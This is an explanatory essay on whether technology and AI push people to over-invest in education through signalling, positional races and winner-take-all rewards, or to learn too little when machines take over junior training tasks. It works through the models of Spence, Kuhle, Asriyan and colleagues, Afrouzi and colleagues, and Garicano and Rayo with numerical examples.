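The second mistake can be expensive. Suppose a year of study costs 50,000, as before, but raises pay only from 40,000 to 42,000. Over 40 years the gain is worth about 40,000 today, so the year loses 10,000. Now suppose a worker wrongly believes that robots will cut pay to 36,000 for people without the extra year. The year then appears to cost 46,000 and to add 6,000 a year, worth about 119,000. The worker enrols expecting to come out 73,000 ahead and ends up 10,000 behind. If pay reflects output, society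 loses too. The false belief alone would cause this over-investment, even without robots or a race.

The Norwegian elasticity estimate also depends on what young people expected. Bennett and colleagues calculate it from the pay gap that emerged, and acknowledge that this is valid only if young people foresaw that gap correctly. If 16-year-olds expected the gap to grow by 30% instead of 15%, their true responsiveness was about half the estimate.

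Polls about technology record what people believe or intend, and are often vague about what they do. In one American poll cited in EIG's *How Students and Recent Grads are Responding to the Rise of AI*, 42% of students on bachelor's courses had reconsidered their choice of degree because of AI, but they were not asked whether they were moving towards AI or away from it.

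## Why might technology push people into an educational arms race?

People race each other to get more education when part of the reward comes at other people's expense. Economists described such races long before they studied robots. Technology can start or speed up a race by raising the pay of those who come out ahead. In Kuhle's model, better technology increases what people stand to gain or lose.

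### Study as a signal to employers

Employers often can't tell how productive an applicant is. Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, worked out what happens if employers use education as a clue. In Spence's example, less able workers produce 1 and more able workers produce 2. Education adds nothing to what either group produces, but y units of it cost a less able worker y and a more able worker only y/2, counting effort as well as money.

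Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else. A less able worker who studied would be left with 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, which is less than 1, so that worker doesn't study. A more able worker who studies is left with 2 − 0.75 = 1.25, which is more than 1, so that worker does study. Employers then find that educated workers do produce 2, so they keep the rule.

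If the groups are equal in size and nobody can study, employers pay everyone the average, 1.5. Both groups are then better off than when education serves as a signal, which leaves the less able workers with 1 and the abler ones with 1.25. But an abler worker who skipped education while the others kept studying would be worse off, getting only 1.

Any requirement between 1 and 2 units separates the groups equally well. Each abler worker spends 0.55 if the requirement is 1.1 units and 0.95 if it is 1.9, but employers learn the same thing. Nothing in the market pushes the requirement down towards 1 unit, which is why Spence calls systematic over-investment "a distinct possibility". A requirement can survive even if it separates nobody. If employers pay the average of 1.5 to people with 0.4 units and 1 to people with less, everyone gets the 0.4 units and employers learn nothing.

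Spence accepts that knowing who is able is useful, because employers can then give demanding jobs to the people who will do them well. His example leaves out that benefit, since each worker in it produces the same amount in any job. Abler workers can also gain from the signal if they are a small minority, because without it employers would pay them almost the same as everyone else. Autor, in lecture notes on Spence's paper, makes the more limited point that the information may be worth less to society than it costs to convey, even though each person has a reason to convey it.

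Technology can raise the education requirement by widening the pay gap between abler and less able workers. Suppose new software raises what abler workers produce from 2 to 3 and does nothing for the others. A requirement of 1.5 units no longer separates the groups, because a less able worker who met it would be left with 3 − 1.5 = 1.5, more than the 1 they would earn without studying. The lowest requirement that separates the groups rises from 1 unit to 2, and its cost to an abler worker rises from 0.5 to 1, so half of the extra output goes into study that produces nothing.

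Technology can also make the signal easier to fake. If an AI tool cuts the cost of the signal by a quarter only for less able workers, the lowest workable requirement in the original example rises from 1 to about 1.33. *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* (2026) derives this effect for work that people produce to show their ability. It also finds that competition between AI providers can lead people to spend more on signalling than they would with a single provider. Hard evidence of ability can make the extra spending unnecessary.

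In the model in *AI and the Market for Signals* (Cetemen and Ozdenoren, 2026), workers can buy AI output and submit it as their own. Less able workers buy some of their work, which raises the standard the most able must meet to stand out. Unless AI is very cheap, the most able therefore work harder than they did before it existed. If the submitted work has no value of its own, as with a graded problem set, and employers can still tell who is more able, no worker gains from access to AI.

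### Long hours at law firms

Akerlof's *The Economics of Caste and of the Rat Race* (1976, reprinted 2009) applied similar reasoning to working conditions. It starts from the fact that information is hard to obtain, so people judge one another by a few easily observed traits. Those traits then become worth acquiring for their own sake.

Law firms are the standard example. Suppose a firm's lawyers share its profits, and some want to work 60 hours a week while others want to work 45. The hard workers want to share profits only with one another, but the firm can't ask applicants which kind they are, because everyone would claim to be a hard worker. It can instead demand 70 hours, which only the hard workers will accept. They then work ten hours more than they want to, to keep the others out.

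Landers, Rebitzer and Taylor (1996), in *Rat Race Redux*, argue that large American law firms work much like this. Partners share income, so they want to promote people who are inclined to work hard, and they judge this partly by the hours an associate bills to clients. Associates respond by working inefficiently long hours.

Barlevy and Neal (2017), in *Allocating Effort and Talent in Professional Labor Markets*, explain the same long hours as an efficient way to find talent. In their model, new associates don't yet know whether they have the talent to be partners, and the more work they do, the more future partners the firm discovers. A planner would therefore choose the same hours. Consistent with this, lawyers with about ten years' experience who leave the partnership track cut their hours significantly, even though their hourly pay often rises. Long study could also be partly an efficient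 way to find out who is suited to what, so its length alone doesn't prove that students are in an arms race.

### Good jobs in fixed supply

In *Social Limits to Growth* (1976), the economist Fred Hirsch described another kind of race, in which people compete for things that nobody can produce more of, such as beachfront or the top jobs in a company. He called these positional goods. *What is a positional good?* (Tyssedal, 2025) defines them as scarce goods whose supply can increase little or not at all without a loss of quality, at least in the short or medium term.

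When many people apply for three attractive jobs, the three with the best qualifications get them. As more people get degrees, employers screen harder, and applicants need more education to get the same jobs. Hirsch called this a lengthening obstacle course. The Harvard Crimson's *Progress on Tiptoe* (1977), a review of Hirsch's book, illustrates the problem with a circus crowd in which one man stands on tiptoe to see better and soon everyone is on tiptoe.

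*Defensive Education* quotes an older account of the labour market as a competition for jobs. In the usual theory, another person's degree cannot hurt my prospects if I have less education. It can if we are competing for the same jobs, and *Defensive Education* describes how more study may then become "a defensive necessity" for students.

The argument does not require anyone to care about status. Tyssedal stresses that people who want a leadership job only because the work is interesting still compete for it and cause waste. The argument also implies that technology can intensify the race for good jobs even if pay gaps don't change and everyone gets richer, because as machines make food and clothing cheaper, people are freer to pursue things that machines cannot multiply. But an economy can create some new leadership jobs, and Tyssedal notes that when supply is only nearly fixed, one person's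 gain need not be exactly another's loss.

### Winner-take-all pay

In some occupations, a few people at the top get most of the rewards. Robert Frank, an economist at Cornell, argued in The American Prospect in the 1990s that technology was spreading this pattern from sport and entertainment to law, consulting and management. Recordings let the best musicians reach listeners who would once have heard local performers, and cheaper transport lets the best tyre maker sell worldwide. Frank and Cook add in *Winner-Take-All Markets* (2013) that pay in such markets depends more on rank than on productivity in the usual sense.

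Too many people then enter the contest. Suppose the best singer in a country will earn 1,000,000 and the losers will earn nothing, while any of them could earn 40,000 in another job. If everyone has the same chance, people keep entering until there are 25 contestants, because a one-in-25 chance of 1,000,000 is worth 40,000. The best of 25 singers may be only slightly better than the best of five. If listeners value the improvement at 50,000, society gains that much but loses the 800,000 that the 20 extra contestants would have produced in other jobs. If technology then doubles the winner's audience and the prize, 50 people enter.

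Contestants also spend too much on improving their own chances, because each ignores the harm to the others' chances. The American Prospect essay compares this to steroids in sport, which endanger athletes' health but leave the competitive balance unchanged when everyone takes them.

In this argument, people over-invest even if the winners are worth what they are paid. Each contestant considers the whole prize, but society gains only as much as the new winner is better than the person who would otherwise have won. Frank concludes in his essay that higher taxes on top earners might increase economic growth by moving some contestants into other work.

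### Pay that rises exponentially with skill

In Kuhle's model, unlike Spence's example, study makes people more productive. A person with skill y earns

pay = A × e^(cy)

where A is a baseline and c is the level of technology, which sets how strongly pay responds to skill. Each extra unit of skill multiplies pay by the same factor, so it brings more money to someone who is already highly skilled. With A at 1 and c at 0.9, going from a skill of 0 to 1 raises pay from 1 to about 2.5, and going from 1 to 2 raises it from 2.5 to about 6.

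Skill follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Pay then follows a lognormal distribution, in which most people earn less than the average and a few earn far more. Many studies find that wages have roughly this shape. The two averages are

median pay = A × e^(cμ)

mean pay = A × e^(cμ + c²σ²/2)

The ratio of the mean to the median is e^(c²σ²/2), so better technology increases inequality as well as the reward for skill.

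Now let people spend an amount I on education before they know how skilled they will turn out to be. Kuhle's worked case sets their mean skill at ln(I), the natural logarithm of what they spend. Each doubling of spending then adds the same 0.69 to mean skill, so the returns in skill diminish. But pay is exponential in skill, and this largely undoes the effect:

mean pay = A × e^(c²σ²/2) × I^c

Spending 1% more on education raises mean pay by c%. Someone who wants the largest mean pay after costs keeps spending until one more unit adds exactly one unit to mean pay:

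c × A × e^(c²σ²/2) × I^(c−1) = 1

Solving for I gives

I = [c × A × e^(c²σ²/2)]^(1/(1−c))

This works only if c is below 1. As c approaches 1, the exponent 1/(1−c) grows without limit, so small improvements in technology can cause enormous increases in spending. When c is 1 or more, there is no best amount to spend, because people who can spend enough always gain by spending more, until they reach their borrowing limit. Most economic theory of education assumes that returns diminish fast enough to prevent this.

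### When most students lose

With A and σ both equal to 1 and c at 0.9, the best investment costs about 20.0. Mean pay is 22.2, so students gain 2.2 on average. But median pay is only 14.8, so the typical student loses about 5, and 63% of students earn less than their education cost.

| Technology c | Best investment | Mean pay | Median pay | Share who lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.32 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 13% |
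| 0.8 | 1.62 | 2.03 | 1.47 | 55% |
| 0.9 | 20.0 | 22.2 | 14.8 | 63% |
| 0.95 | 2,978 | 3,135 | 1,997 | 66% |

These students lose on their investment, but the group has not over-invested. In this version of the model, people earn what they produce, so total output exceeds the total cost of education. A planner who wanted the largest total gain would have everyone spend the same 20.0, because nobody can tell in advance who will lose. If the students pooled their pay, each would be certain to come out 2.2 ahead.

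The number of losers depends heavily on the assumed link between spending and skill. The inequality in the example is realistic, with mean pay 1.50 times the median, compared with 1.46 in Kuhle's figures for American household income in 2024. The spending is much less realistic. The best investment in this model is always c times mean pay, which is 90% of mean pay in the example, and few people spend that much on education. If a doubling of spending raised mean skill by 0.21 instead of 0.69, people would spend 27% of mean pay and only about 16% would lose. The finding that most students lose therefore comes largely from the choice of ln(I), which Kuhle presents as a special case.

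### When pay depends on outdoing others

To get over-investment, Kuhle assumes that part of the reward for skill comes from beating other people. The motivation is that search engines, operating systems and social media tend to produce monopolies, and the people who found or join the winning firm share in its profits. Person i now earns

pay = A × e^(αc·yᵢ + (1−α)c·(yᵢ − μ))

where μ is the average skill of the whole population. The share α of the reward depends on a person's own skill, and the share 1−α depends on how far that skill is above average. If everyone's skill rises by the same amount, the second part doesn't change.

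A student deciding how much to spend can't affect the average, and so takes it as given. For the student, 1% more spending raises mean pay by c%, just as before. But when everyone spends 1% more, the average rises too, and mean pay goes up by only αc%. Writing K for A × e^(c²σ²/2), the two solutions are

students' choice: I = (cK)^(1/(1−αc))

planner's choice: I = (αcK)^(1/(1−αc))

Dividing the first by the second shows that students spend too much by a factor of

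(1/α)^(1/(1−αc))

If α and c are both 0.5, this is 2^(4/3), or about 2.5. With A and σ equal to 1 and a unit of money worth 100,000, the amounts per person are:

| | Planner's choice | Students' choice |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on education | 18,600 | 46,900 |
| Mean pay | 74,400 | 93,800 |
| Mean pay left after the cost | 55,800 | 46,900 |

The educational arms race raises mean pay by 26% but leaves people 16% worse off. A country with the race would therefore look more successful in income statistics than a country without it.

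In this model, technology can worsen the arms race but doesn't cause it. If α is 1, students choose the right amount of education however advanced technology is. If α is 0.5, raising c from 0.5 to 0.9 increases the factor from 2.5 to 3.5. If a tenth of the reward depends on outdoing others and c is 0.5, students spend about 20% too much. Technology may also lower α by creating more monopolies, which is the link Kuhle has in mind.

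Kuhle applies the same reasoning to firms that train AI models. If users choose whichever chatbot is slightly better than the rest, each firm has a reason to spend as much as it can borrow, even though most will not earn the money back. Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle planned to spend about $700 billion on AI in 2026. Google's planned $185 billion exceeded its 2025 cash flow of $165 billion. Spending on this scale is consistent with a race, but also with firms expecting large profits.

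### Risk and the technology plateau

The argument so far assumes that people care only about their average result. Most people would also accept a lower average income to avoid risk, and economists measure how much lower with the coefficient of relative risk aversion, φ. Suppose someone has an even chance of earning 50,000 or 100,000. If their φ is 0, the lowest certain income they would accept instead is the average, 75,000. That falls to about 70,700 at a φ of 1, 66,700 at 2 and 63,200 at 3.

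For lognormal pay, the certain income that a person values as highly as a random draw from the whole distribution is

certain income = median × e^(−(φ−1)c²σ²/2)

Since median pay is A × e^(cμ), the logarithm of this certain income is

ln(A) + cμ − (φ−1)c²σ²/2

A small rise in c adds μ to this for each unit of c, because skill earns more. It also subtracts (φ−1)cσ², because pay becomes more unequal. The loss grows with c while the gain does not, so for φ above 1 there is a level of technology beyond which further progress makes people worse off in advance:

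c* = μ ÷ [(φ−1)σ²]

Kuhle calls this a technological plateau. Mean income keeps rising as technology advances past it, but people who don't yet know their place in the distribution would rather technology stopped there. If φ is below 1, there is no plateau and they always want more technology.

### Comparing 1975 with 2024

Kuhle then asks whether people would rather take a random place in the American income distribution of 1975 or in that of 2024. In 2024 dollars, median household income rose by 43% between those years, from $58,000 to $83,000. Mean income rose by 78%, from $68,000 to $121,000, although Kuhle describes this as a doubling.

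The ratio of mean to median is e^(c²σ²/2), so the certain income simplifies to

certain income = median ÷ (mean ÷ median)^(φ−1)

| Risk aversion φ | Certain income, 1975 | Certain income, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58,000 | 83,000 |
| 2 | 49,500 | 56,900 |
| 3 | 42,200 | 39,100 |

A moderately risk-averse person would choose 2024 and a very risk-averse person would choose 1975. Setting the two certain incomes equal and taking logarithms gives the cutoff between them:

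φ* = 1 + [change in ln(median)] ÷ [change in ln(mean ÷ median)]

The logarithm of the median rose by 0.358 and that of the ratio by 0.218, so the cutoff for risk aversion is 1 + 0.358 ÷ 0.218, or about 2.6. Kuhle reports 2.5 because of rounding in the model's coefficients before the last step. To show that people are this cautious, Kuhle cites many studies that put risk aversion above 1, but the result holds only if it is above 2.6.

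Schooling, skill and technology drop out of the cutoff formula, leaving only incomes. The formula shows that a very cautious person could prefer the more equal distribution of 1975 despite its lower incomes. This result concerns inequality and doesn't show that anyone studied too much.

The calibration also doesn't show that the United States has passed the plateau. Kuhle measures skill by IQ (mean 100, standard deviation 15) and calculates that c rose from 0.038 in 1975 to 0.058 in 2024. On the same scale, the plateau for someone with a risk aversion of 2.5 is about 0.30, roughly five times the 2024 figure. The cautious person prefers 1975 because the baseline A, which the plateau formula holds constant, fell by more than 80% in the calibration.

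That fall in A is less alarming than it sounds, because A is the income the equation gives for a person with an IQ of zero, and no such person exists. For a person of average IQ, baseline income is the median, which rose by 43%. Changing the zero point of the skill scale moves the plateau but not the cutoff of 2.6, so the cutoff is the more reliable of the two results.

### The rising value of a little more skill

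In the calibration, one more IQ point was worth about 4,500 dollars a year in 1975 and 16,600 in 2024 for someone with an expected IQ of 115. Kuhle sums this over 40 years, so the value of a point rises from about 182,000 dollars to 663,000. Discounted at the 4% used in earlier examples, the 2024 total is about 328,000 dollars, which is still a strong reason to study if studying raises IQ.

The value of an IQ point rose by about half at an IQ of 70 and almost sevenfold at 145. If technology has this effect, the ablest students should feel the most pressure to study. In Norway, college enrolment rose mainly among pupils with weak grades, which doesn't fit that pattern.

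Kuhle also treats these sums as part of the cost of having children, because parents may give up two or three years of college. That cost depends on how much a year of college adds to IQ, which Kuhle puts at one to five points. With the 2024 figures, one point raises expected pay by 6% and five points by 34%. For someone of average IQ, the undiscounted loss over 40 years could therefore range from about $0.6 million (two years at one point each) to $6.7 million (three years at five points each), which is too wide a range to be much use to anyone deciding whether to have a child.

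### How well the assumptions hold up

Kuhle leaves robots out of the model and contrasts it with DeCanio's work on that point. The omission is reasonable because it isolates one cause and shows that evidence of an educational arms race does not establish that robots are replacing workers.

But the omission also means that the model can't explain what happened where robots did arrive. In the model, education costs a fixed sum of money, and nobody gives up pay to study. An equal percentage cut in everyone's pay would shrink the reward for study but not its cost, so people would study less. Enrolment at American two-year colleges instead rose where robots had led to roughly such a cut.

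Kuhle's measure of technology is harder to defend. The value of c comes entirely from the gap between mean and median household income, so anything that widens the gap, such as weaker unions, freer trade or more marriages between two high earners, counts as better technology. The calibration therefore can't test whether technology increased inequality, because it assumes that it did. The best argument for the measure is that a student cares how much skill pays, whatever the reason. Household income is also what families live on, and the figures go back decades. But the first argument only works if the gap reflects pay for skill, and some of it reflects the number of earners in a household.

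IQ has a similar problem, because Kuhle's calculation of c in effect assumes that differences in IQ account for all differences in household income. If skill explained only a quarter of the variation in the logarithm of income, c would be half as large, and an extra point would be worth about half as much. IQ does suit the model, which needs a skill that follows a bell curve, because IQ tests are designed to produce one. The cutoff of 2.6 would be the same on any other scale, but the dollar value of a point, and the costs of having children that follow from it, could change.

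The over-investment result depends on α, the share of the reward that comes from a person's own skill, which Kuhle assumes instead of estimating. Better data might not help much in estimating it. Huntington-Klein (2018), in *Human Capital vs. Signaling is Empirically Unresolvable*, considers a related question, how far education raises pay by building skills and how far by signalling ability. The evidence generally rules out that the effect is all skill or all signalling, but Huntington-Klein argues that we can learn little more from data. The rewards in Kuhle's model come from beating rivals to monopoly profits, which is different from signalling, but separating them from pay for useful skill is likely to be just as hard.

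In Kuhle's model, students over-invest if any part of the reward for education, however small, comes from outdoing others, because other people's education can only lower a person's pay. In practice, better-educated colleagues can also raise a person's pay, so students over-invest only if the harm from better-educated rivals is larger than this benefit. If the two are equal, students spend exactly what a planner would choose.

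## When would machines lead people to learn too little, or the wrong things?

In Kuhle's model, better technology leads people to spend more on education because it raises the reward for skill. But someone who expects machines to take over a skill has less reason to learn it. Firms may also give machines the simple work that teaches beginners their trade, and schools may concentrate on skills that machines will soon make less valuable. People may then learn too little, or the wrong things, even if enrolment keeps rising.

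### A payoff that could end in any year

In the earlier example, a year of study cost 50,000 and raised pay by 3,000 a year, so it lost money if the skill lasted only 15 years. Students don't know how long a skill will last. Suppose there is a 2% chance each year that a machine makes the skill worthless. It then has a 67% chance of lasting at least 20 years and a 45% chance of lasting at least 40. On average, the gains are worth about 44,000 today, which is less than the year of study costs, compared with 59,000 without the risk. With a yearly risk of 1%, they are worth about 51,000, just above the cost.

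The 2% annual risk of losing the skilled job to a machine has the same effect as raising the interest rate from 4% to about 6.1%, so it most reduces the value of training that takes decades to pay for itself. It discourages study only if the risk is higher for the skilled job than for the job the student would otherwise do.

### The value of waiting

A student who is unsure whether a skill will last can wait before deciding whether to study it. Jacobs (2007), in *Real Options and Human Capital Investment*, points out that nobody can sell an education that turns out badly, but people can choose when to enrol. Someone who enrols now gives up the chance to find out more first. Economists call that chance a real option, after the financial contract that lets its owner decide later whether to buy a share.

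Suppose engineers are testing a machine that has an even chance of working, and everyone will know the result in a year. If it fails, the year of study will add 4,500 a year to pay. If it works, the study will add only 1,500. The average gain is still 3,000, so a student who enrols today comes out about 9,000 ahead on average. A student who instead takes a job for a year can wait for the result and enrol only if the machine fails. That plan is worth about 18,000 today, after allowing for the delay and one year less of higher pay. If the gain could still turn out 50% above or below its average, enrolling at once would be the better plan only if the average were above about 4,600 a year. Without the option to wait, an average gain of about 2,500 would be enough to justify enrolling.

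Jacobs uses this reasoning to explain why returns to higher education are well above the interest rate. High returns therefore don't prove that people are learning too little. If pay reflects output, waiting is also best for society in this example, because half the time it avoids spending 50,000 on a skill worth less than 30,000.

But waiting helps only if it brings information. In the basic version of the model, all uncertainty ends after one year. Jacobs considers this more realistic for students' doubts about their own ability than for doubts about the labour market. A student who wonders what AI will be able to do in twenty years will not know much more after waiting a year.

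Hogan and Walker (2005), in *Education Choice under Uncertainty*, use the same theory of options but reach the opposite conclusion. Their model assumes that people cannot return to education once they leave, and they support this by noting that few do. Someone still in education can stay if the available jobs are poor and leave if they are good, so more uncertainty makes people study longer. Jacobs objects that people can in practice return, and that the result requires students to enjoy studying for its own sake.

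Both may be right about different people. A 17-year-old may stay at school until the outlook is clearer, while a 40-year-old with a job may put off retraining for the same reason. *Uncertainty, education, and the school-to-work transition* (2008) found that young Brazilians got more schooling where job prospects were more uncertain. That fits Hogan and Walker's model, but work may also be scarce in those places, which alone would reduce the pay people give up by studying.

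*Job Anxiety in Post-Secondary Computer Science Students Caused by Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found only mild reactions to AI, although these students have more reason than most to worry about it. On a seven-point scale, they averaged 3.6 on whether AI had led them to reskill or want to, and 3.2 on whether it had made them consider leaving their field. In interviews for *Stuck in a Spiral* (2026), some students described classmates who stay enrolled but let AI do their work, and one said that others were giving up because they had decided they would never get a job. These are second-hand accounts from a few people, but if the behaviour is common, enrolment figures overstate how much students are investing in skills.

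### Junior work as training

People also learn a lot after they leave education. Senior lawyers usually spent years reviewing contracts before advising clients. In *Automation, Learning, and Career Dynamics*, Afrouzi, Blanco and colleagues (2026) describe such junior tasks as "the curriculum" through which workers gain their skills.

Some evidence suggests that people learn less when machines do the work for them. *Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) cites a study of programmers who used AI while learning a new software library. They gained little speed on average and were later worse at reading and debugging code without help. Experienced workers can lose skills too. After doctors had routinely used AI in colonoscopies, the rate at which they found adenomas (growths that can become cancerous) when working without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

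The loss of junior tasks can also discourage people from entering a career. Beginners often accept low pay in return for experience that will raise their pay later. If machines lower junior pay further, fewer people may think the experience is worth it.

### Automation that is barely worth adopting

Asriyan, Reichardt and Shelegia (2026), in *Immiserizing Automation*, use a model of this choice to show that automating junior tasks can make an economy poorer. People work for two periods. In the traditional sector they earn 1 in each. In the modern sector they do junior tasks when young, and only those who have done so can do the better-paid senior tasks later. The modern sector's output is

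S^α × (J + k)^(1−α)

where S is senior labour, J is junior labour and k is junior work done by machines. The number α is the share of the sector's output that goes to senior workers. If one unit of machine work costs χ, long-run pay per unit of productivity is

junior pay = χ or 1 − α, whichever is smaller

senior pay = α × [(1 − α) ÷ junior pay]^((1−α)/α)

Firms start using the machines when χ falls below 1 − α. Junior pay then falls to the cost of the machines, because a machine does exactly the same work. Senior pay rises because each senior worker now has more junior work to build on.

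Suppose α is 0.6 and one unit of pay in the second period is worth 1/1.25, or 0.8, in the first. Without automation, the modern career is worth 0.4 + 0.6 ÷ 1.25 = 0.880 per unit of a worker's productivity, and the traditional career is worth 1 + 1 ÷ 1.25 = 1.8. People therefore choose the modern career if their productivity there is at least 1.8 ÷ 0.880, or about 2.045.

| Cost of machine work | Junior pay | Senior pay | Value of the career today | Productivity needed to enter |
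|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 or more (no automation) | 0.400 | 0.600 | 0.880 | 2.045 |
| 0.38 | 0.380 | 0.621 | 0.877 | 2.053 |
| 0.30 | 0.300 | 0.727 | 0.881 | 2.042 |

When the machines cost 0.38, they save firms very little, so there is almost nothing extra to share out. Junior workers lose 0.020 and senior workers gain 0.021. Because the gain comes later, it is worth only 0.017 to someone choosing a career, so fewer people enter. The career is least attractive when the machines cost about 0.35. It regains its original value when the cost falls to about 0.305, and at lower costs it attracts more people than it originally did.

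In the full model, the interest rate can also change. When more of their pay comes later, people in the modern career want to borrow more while young, which tends to raise the rate. When fewer people enter that career, total borrowing falls, which tends to lower it. The rate can end up higher or lower, but Asriyan and colleagues prove that barely useful automation always shrinks the modern sector and lowers long-run output.

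### Why lower output can still be efficient

The loss of output comes from people who only just preferred the modern career. Someone with a productivity of 2.045 produces 0.818 when young and 1.227 when old, a total of 2.045. In the traditional sector they would produce 1 in each period, a total of 2. If they switch to that sector, the economy gains 0.182 in the first period and loses 0.227 in the second.

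Suppose one such person in each generation switches. In the first period the economy only gains, and has more to consume, because the workers who are already senior still have their experience. In every later period, the loss from an old switcher exceeds the gain from a young one by 0.045, so output and consumption are lower. At the interest rate in the example, these later losses have a present value of 0.182, exactly equal to the first-period gain.

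The outcome is Pareto efficient, meaning no policy could make anyone better off without making someone else worse off. Workers who are already senior when the machines arrive get higher pay without ever having earned the lower junior pay, and preventing the fall in output would harm them or someone else. People who choose the modern career later are worse off than they would have been without automation.

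So a fall in learning, and even in national output, doesn't prove that people invest too little by the standard used for over-investment, because in this model they bear the full costs of their choices and receive the full benefits. The results also don't depend on difficulties with borrowing. Asriyan and colleagues find that limits on borrowing can make the fall in output larger or smaller, because they also lower the interest rate.

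### Evidence from American industries

If the theory is right, automating junior tasks should reduce an industry's employment more than automating senior tasks. Asriyan and colleagues test this with American census data from 1970 to 2020. They measure how exposed each occupation is to robots by comparing descriptions of its tasks with the text of robot patents. An industry has a high "junior bias" if its younger workers worked in the more exposed occupations in 1980.

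Among industries with the same overall exposure, those with a junior bias one standard deviation higher lost about 10% more employment. Before 1990, junior bias was unrelated to changes in employment. The results for software are similar. The average age of workers also rose in industries with more junior bias, as it would if fewer young people entered.

The evidence doesn't show why fewer people entered. In the model, young workers choose other careers because pay comes too late. But employers may have stopped hiring beginners, as German manufacturers did when robots arrived, because this was easier than dismissing experienced staff. That would also reduce employment and raise workers' average age, even if young people wanted the careers as much as before. Data on pay over people's careers, or on applications for junior jobs, could help separate the two explanations.

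### When employers ignore what juniors learn

In the model by Afrouzi and colleagues, the market outcome is inefficient. A firm that leaves work to its juniors bears the cost, but other employers in the industry benefit from the skills the juniors gain. The firm therefore ignores this learning when it decides what to automate. Juniors can't solve the problem by accepting lower pay, because one person's pay cut is too small to change how a large firm organises its work, and each would rather others took the cut.

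Workers' skills grow faster when people do a wider range of tasks. Machines reduce that range by taking over existing tasks, but managers also use the technology to create new ones, and more skilled managers create more. If each task left to people adds 0.05% a year to a worker's skill, then in an economy with 140 tasks, 50 of them done by machines, skill grows by 4.5% a year and reaches 2.4 times its starting level in 20 years. With 100 tasks, 70 of them done by machines, skill grows by 1.5% a year and rises by only about a third over the same period.

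Both outcomes can sustain themselves with the same machines at the same price, and economists call each one an equilibrium. Where people learn quickly, they put off becoming managers, so skilled workers are plentiful and cheap relative to what they produce, and firms have less reason to automate. Where people learn slowly, they become managers early and with little skill. Workers are then scarce and expensive, so firms automate more, which keeps learning slow.

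Cheaper technology speeds up learning in the equilibrium where it is already fast, because skilled managers add more tasks than machines take away. In the slow-learning equilibrium, machines take away more tasks than managers add, so learning slows further. If the technology is cheap enough, machines may do all the junior work and learning on the job may stop. Afrouzi and colleagues call this a human-capital trap. In the trap, output and new workers' lifetime income are lower than they could be with the same technology. But firms' profits are nearly the same in both equilibria, so employers have little reason to try to escape.

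The remedy in the model is a tax on the profits from automating tasks and a subsidy for spending on new ones, both at the rate

1 − (1 − κ)^(η−1)

Here κ is the benefit of learning that firms ignore, as a share of the worker's wage, and η is how easily one task's output can replace another's. Afrouzi and colleagues set η to 4 in their numerical example. If κ were 5%, the tax and the subsidy would both be about 14%. Taxing the technology itself could backfire, because managers need the technology to create new tasks.

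It is unknown whether real economies face this trap. Afrouzi and colleagues chose the values in their example instead of estimating them from data. The trap matters most where people learn a lot from their tasks. The assumption that firms ignore learning may also be too strong. In Singh and colleagues' model, firms with similar pay compete for workers by offering better chances to learn. If workers care enough about learning, firms let them practise even on tasks that AI does better. But firms then tend to favour workers who are already fairly skilled, so competition may do little for beginners.

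### Who pays for the training?

Becker argued that an employer will not pay for training that workers can use in another job, so trainees have to pay for it through lower wages. In practice, they often do routine work in exchange for training. According to Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem*, a law firm can charge clients $400 to $600 an hour for a first-year lawyer's contract reviews, and that revenue helps to pay for the training. If AI reviews the contracts, the new lawyer has less to offer in return. The economist Luis Rayo makes a similar point about apprentices in Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026).

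*Training in the Age of AI* (Garicano and Rayo, 2025) shows when the bargain survives. If a fully trained worker produces more than e (about 2.72) times as much as a novice who knows just enough to do better than AI, the career is at least as profitable as before AI. Suppose a trained lawyer produces 300,000 a year and the novice 100,000, a ratio of 3. If AI improves until a novice must produce 150,000 to beat it, the ratio falls to 2 and the career is at risk. But if AI also helps the trained lawyer produce 450,000, the ratio returns to 3.

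A simplified calculation shows where e comes from. Suppose a trainee works unpaid and can leave at any time with the skills already learned. To keep the trainee, the firm has to teach fast enough for the trainee's output to grow at the interest rate r. If training lasts T years, output starts at e^(−rT) of its final level, and the firm's gain is worth T × e^(−rT) years of a trained worker's output. The gain is largest when T is 1/r, or ten years at an interest rate of 10%. The trainee then starts at 1/e of the final level, about 37%. An AI that can only do work below that level replaces nothing the trainee would have done. A better AI forces the firm to start trainees at a higher level, which shortens the training to about seven years if a trained worker produces twice as much as the AI.

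*Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025) models who trains whom. Novices want to learn from the best experts, but they have no savings and cannot borrow against their future skills, because a lender could not seize them. The most they can offer is to work for nothing. Ide sees the long hours of junior bankers and lawyers partly as something they give in exchange for training, whereas the models in the previous section treated such hours as a way to screen for hard workers or find talent.

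Suppose there are 100 novices and each expert needs four, so the best 25 experts train all of them. If machines then take over one of the four novice jobs under each expert, the best 25 experts need only 75 novices, and the other 25 novices work for less able experts. Every novice still has a job, and output rises at first because more experts can now produce. But novices in the model end up as skilled as the expert they worked for, so a quarter of the next generation is less skilled than it would have been. Growth slows, and the total income of present and future generations can fall, which a count of junior jobs would not show.

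If novices could borrow, some would pay to keep their places with the best experts. Novices would also keep their places if automation saved the experts enough time to run more projects. Ide thinks early evidence on AI fits the loss of places better than this more hopeful case.

Ide's results differ from those of Asriyan and colleagues, in whose model workers can borrow freely and still learn less. Ide's results also point to a different remedy from the tax and subsidy, because better ways to finance training would help directly. Kellogg Insight mentions grants, loans and contracts that commit trainees to lower pay after training, but notes that all of them are costly. Rayo would rather universities taught students enough to be more useful than AI from their first day at work. People might then spend longer at college because they can no longer learn at work, and could still learn less overall.

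### Booms and shortages in popular subjects

People can also study for the right length of time but choose the wrong subject. Suppose 100 people a year qualify as robot engineers, and qualifying adds 3,000 a year to their pay. A wave of automation raises this premium to 5,000, and 140 students enrol in response. When they graduate, the extra competition cuts the premium to 3,400. The next students see only 3,400, so 108 enrol. When they graduate, the shortage pushes the premium back up to about 4,700. The swings get smaller each time, and enrolment eventually settles at about 122 a year, with a premium of about 4,100.

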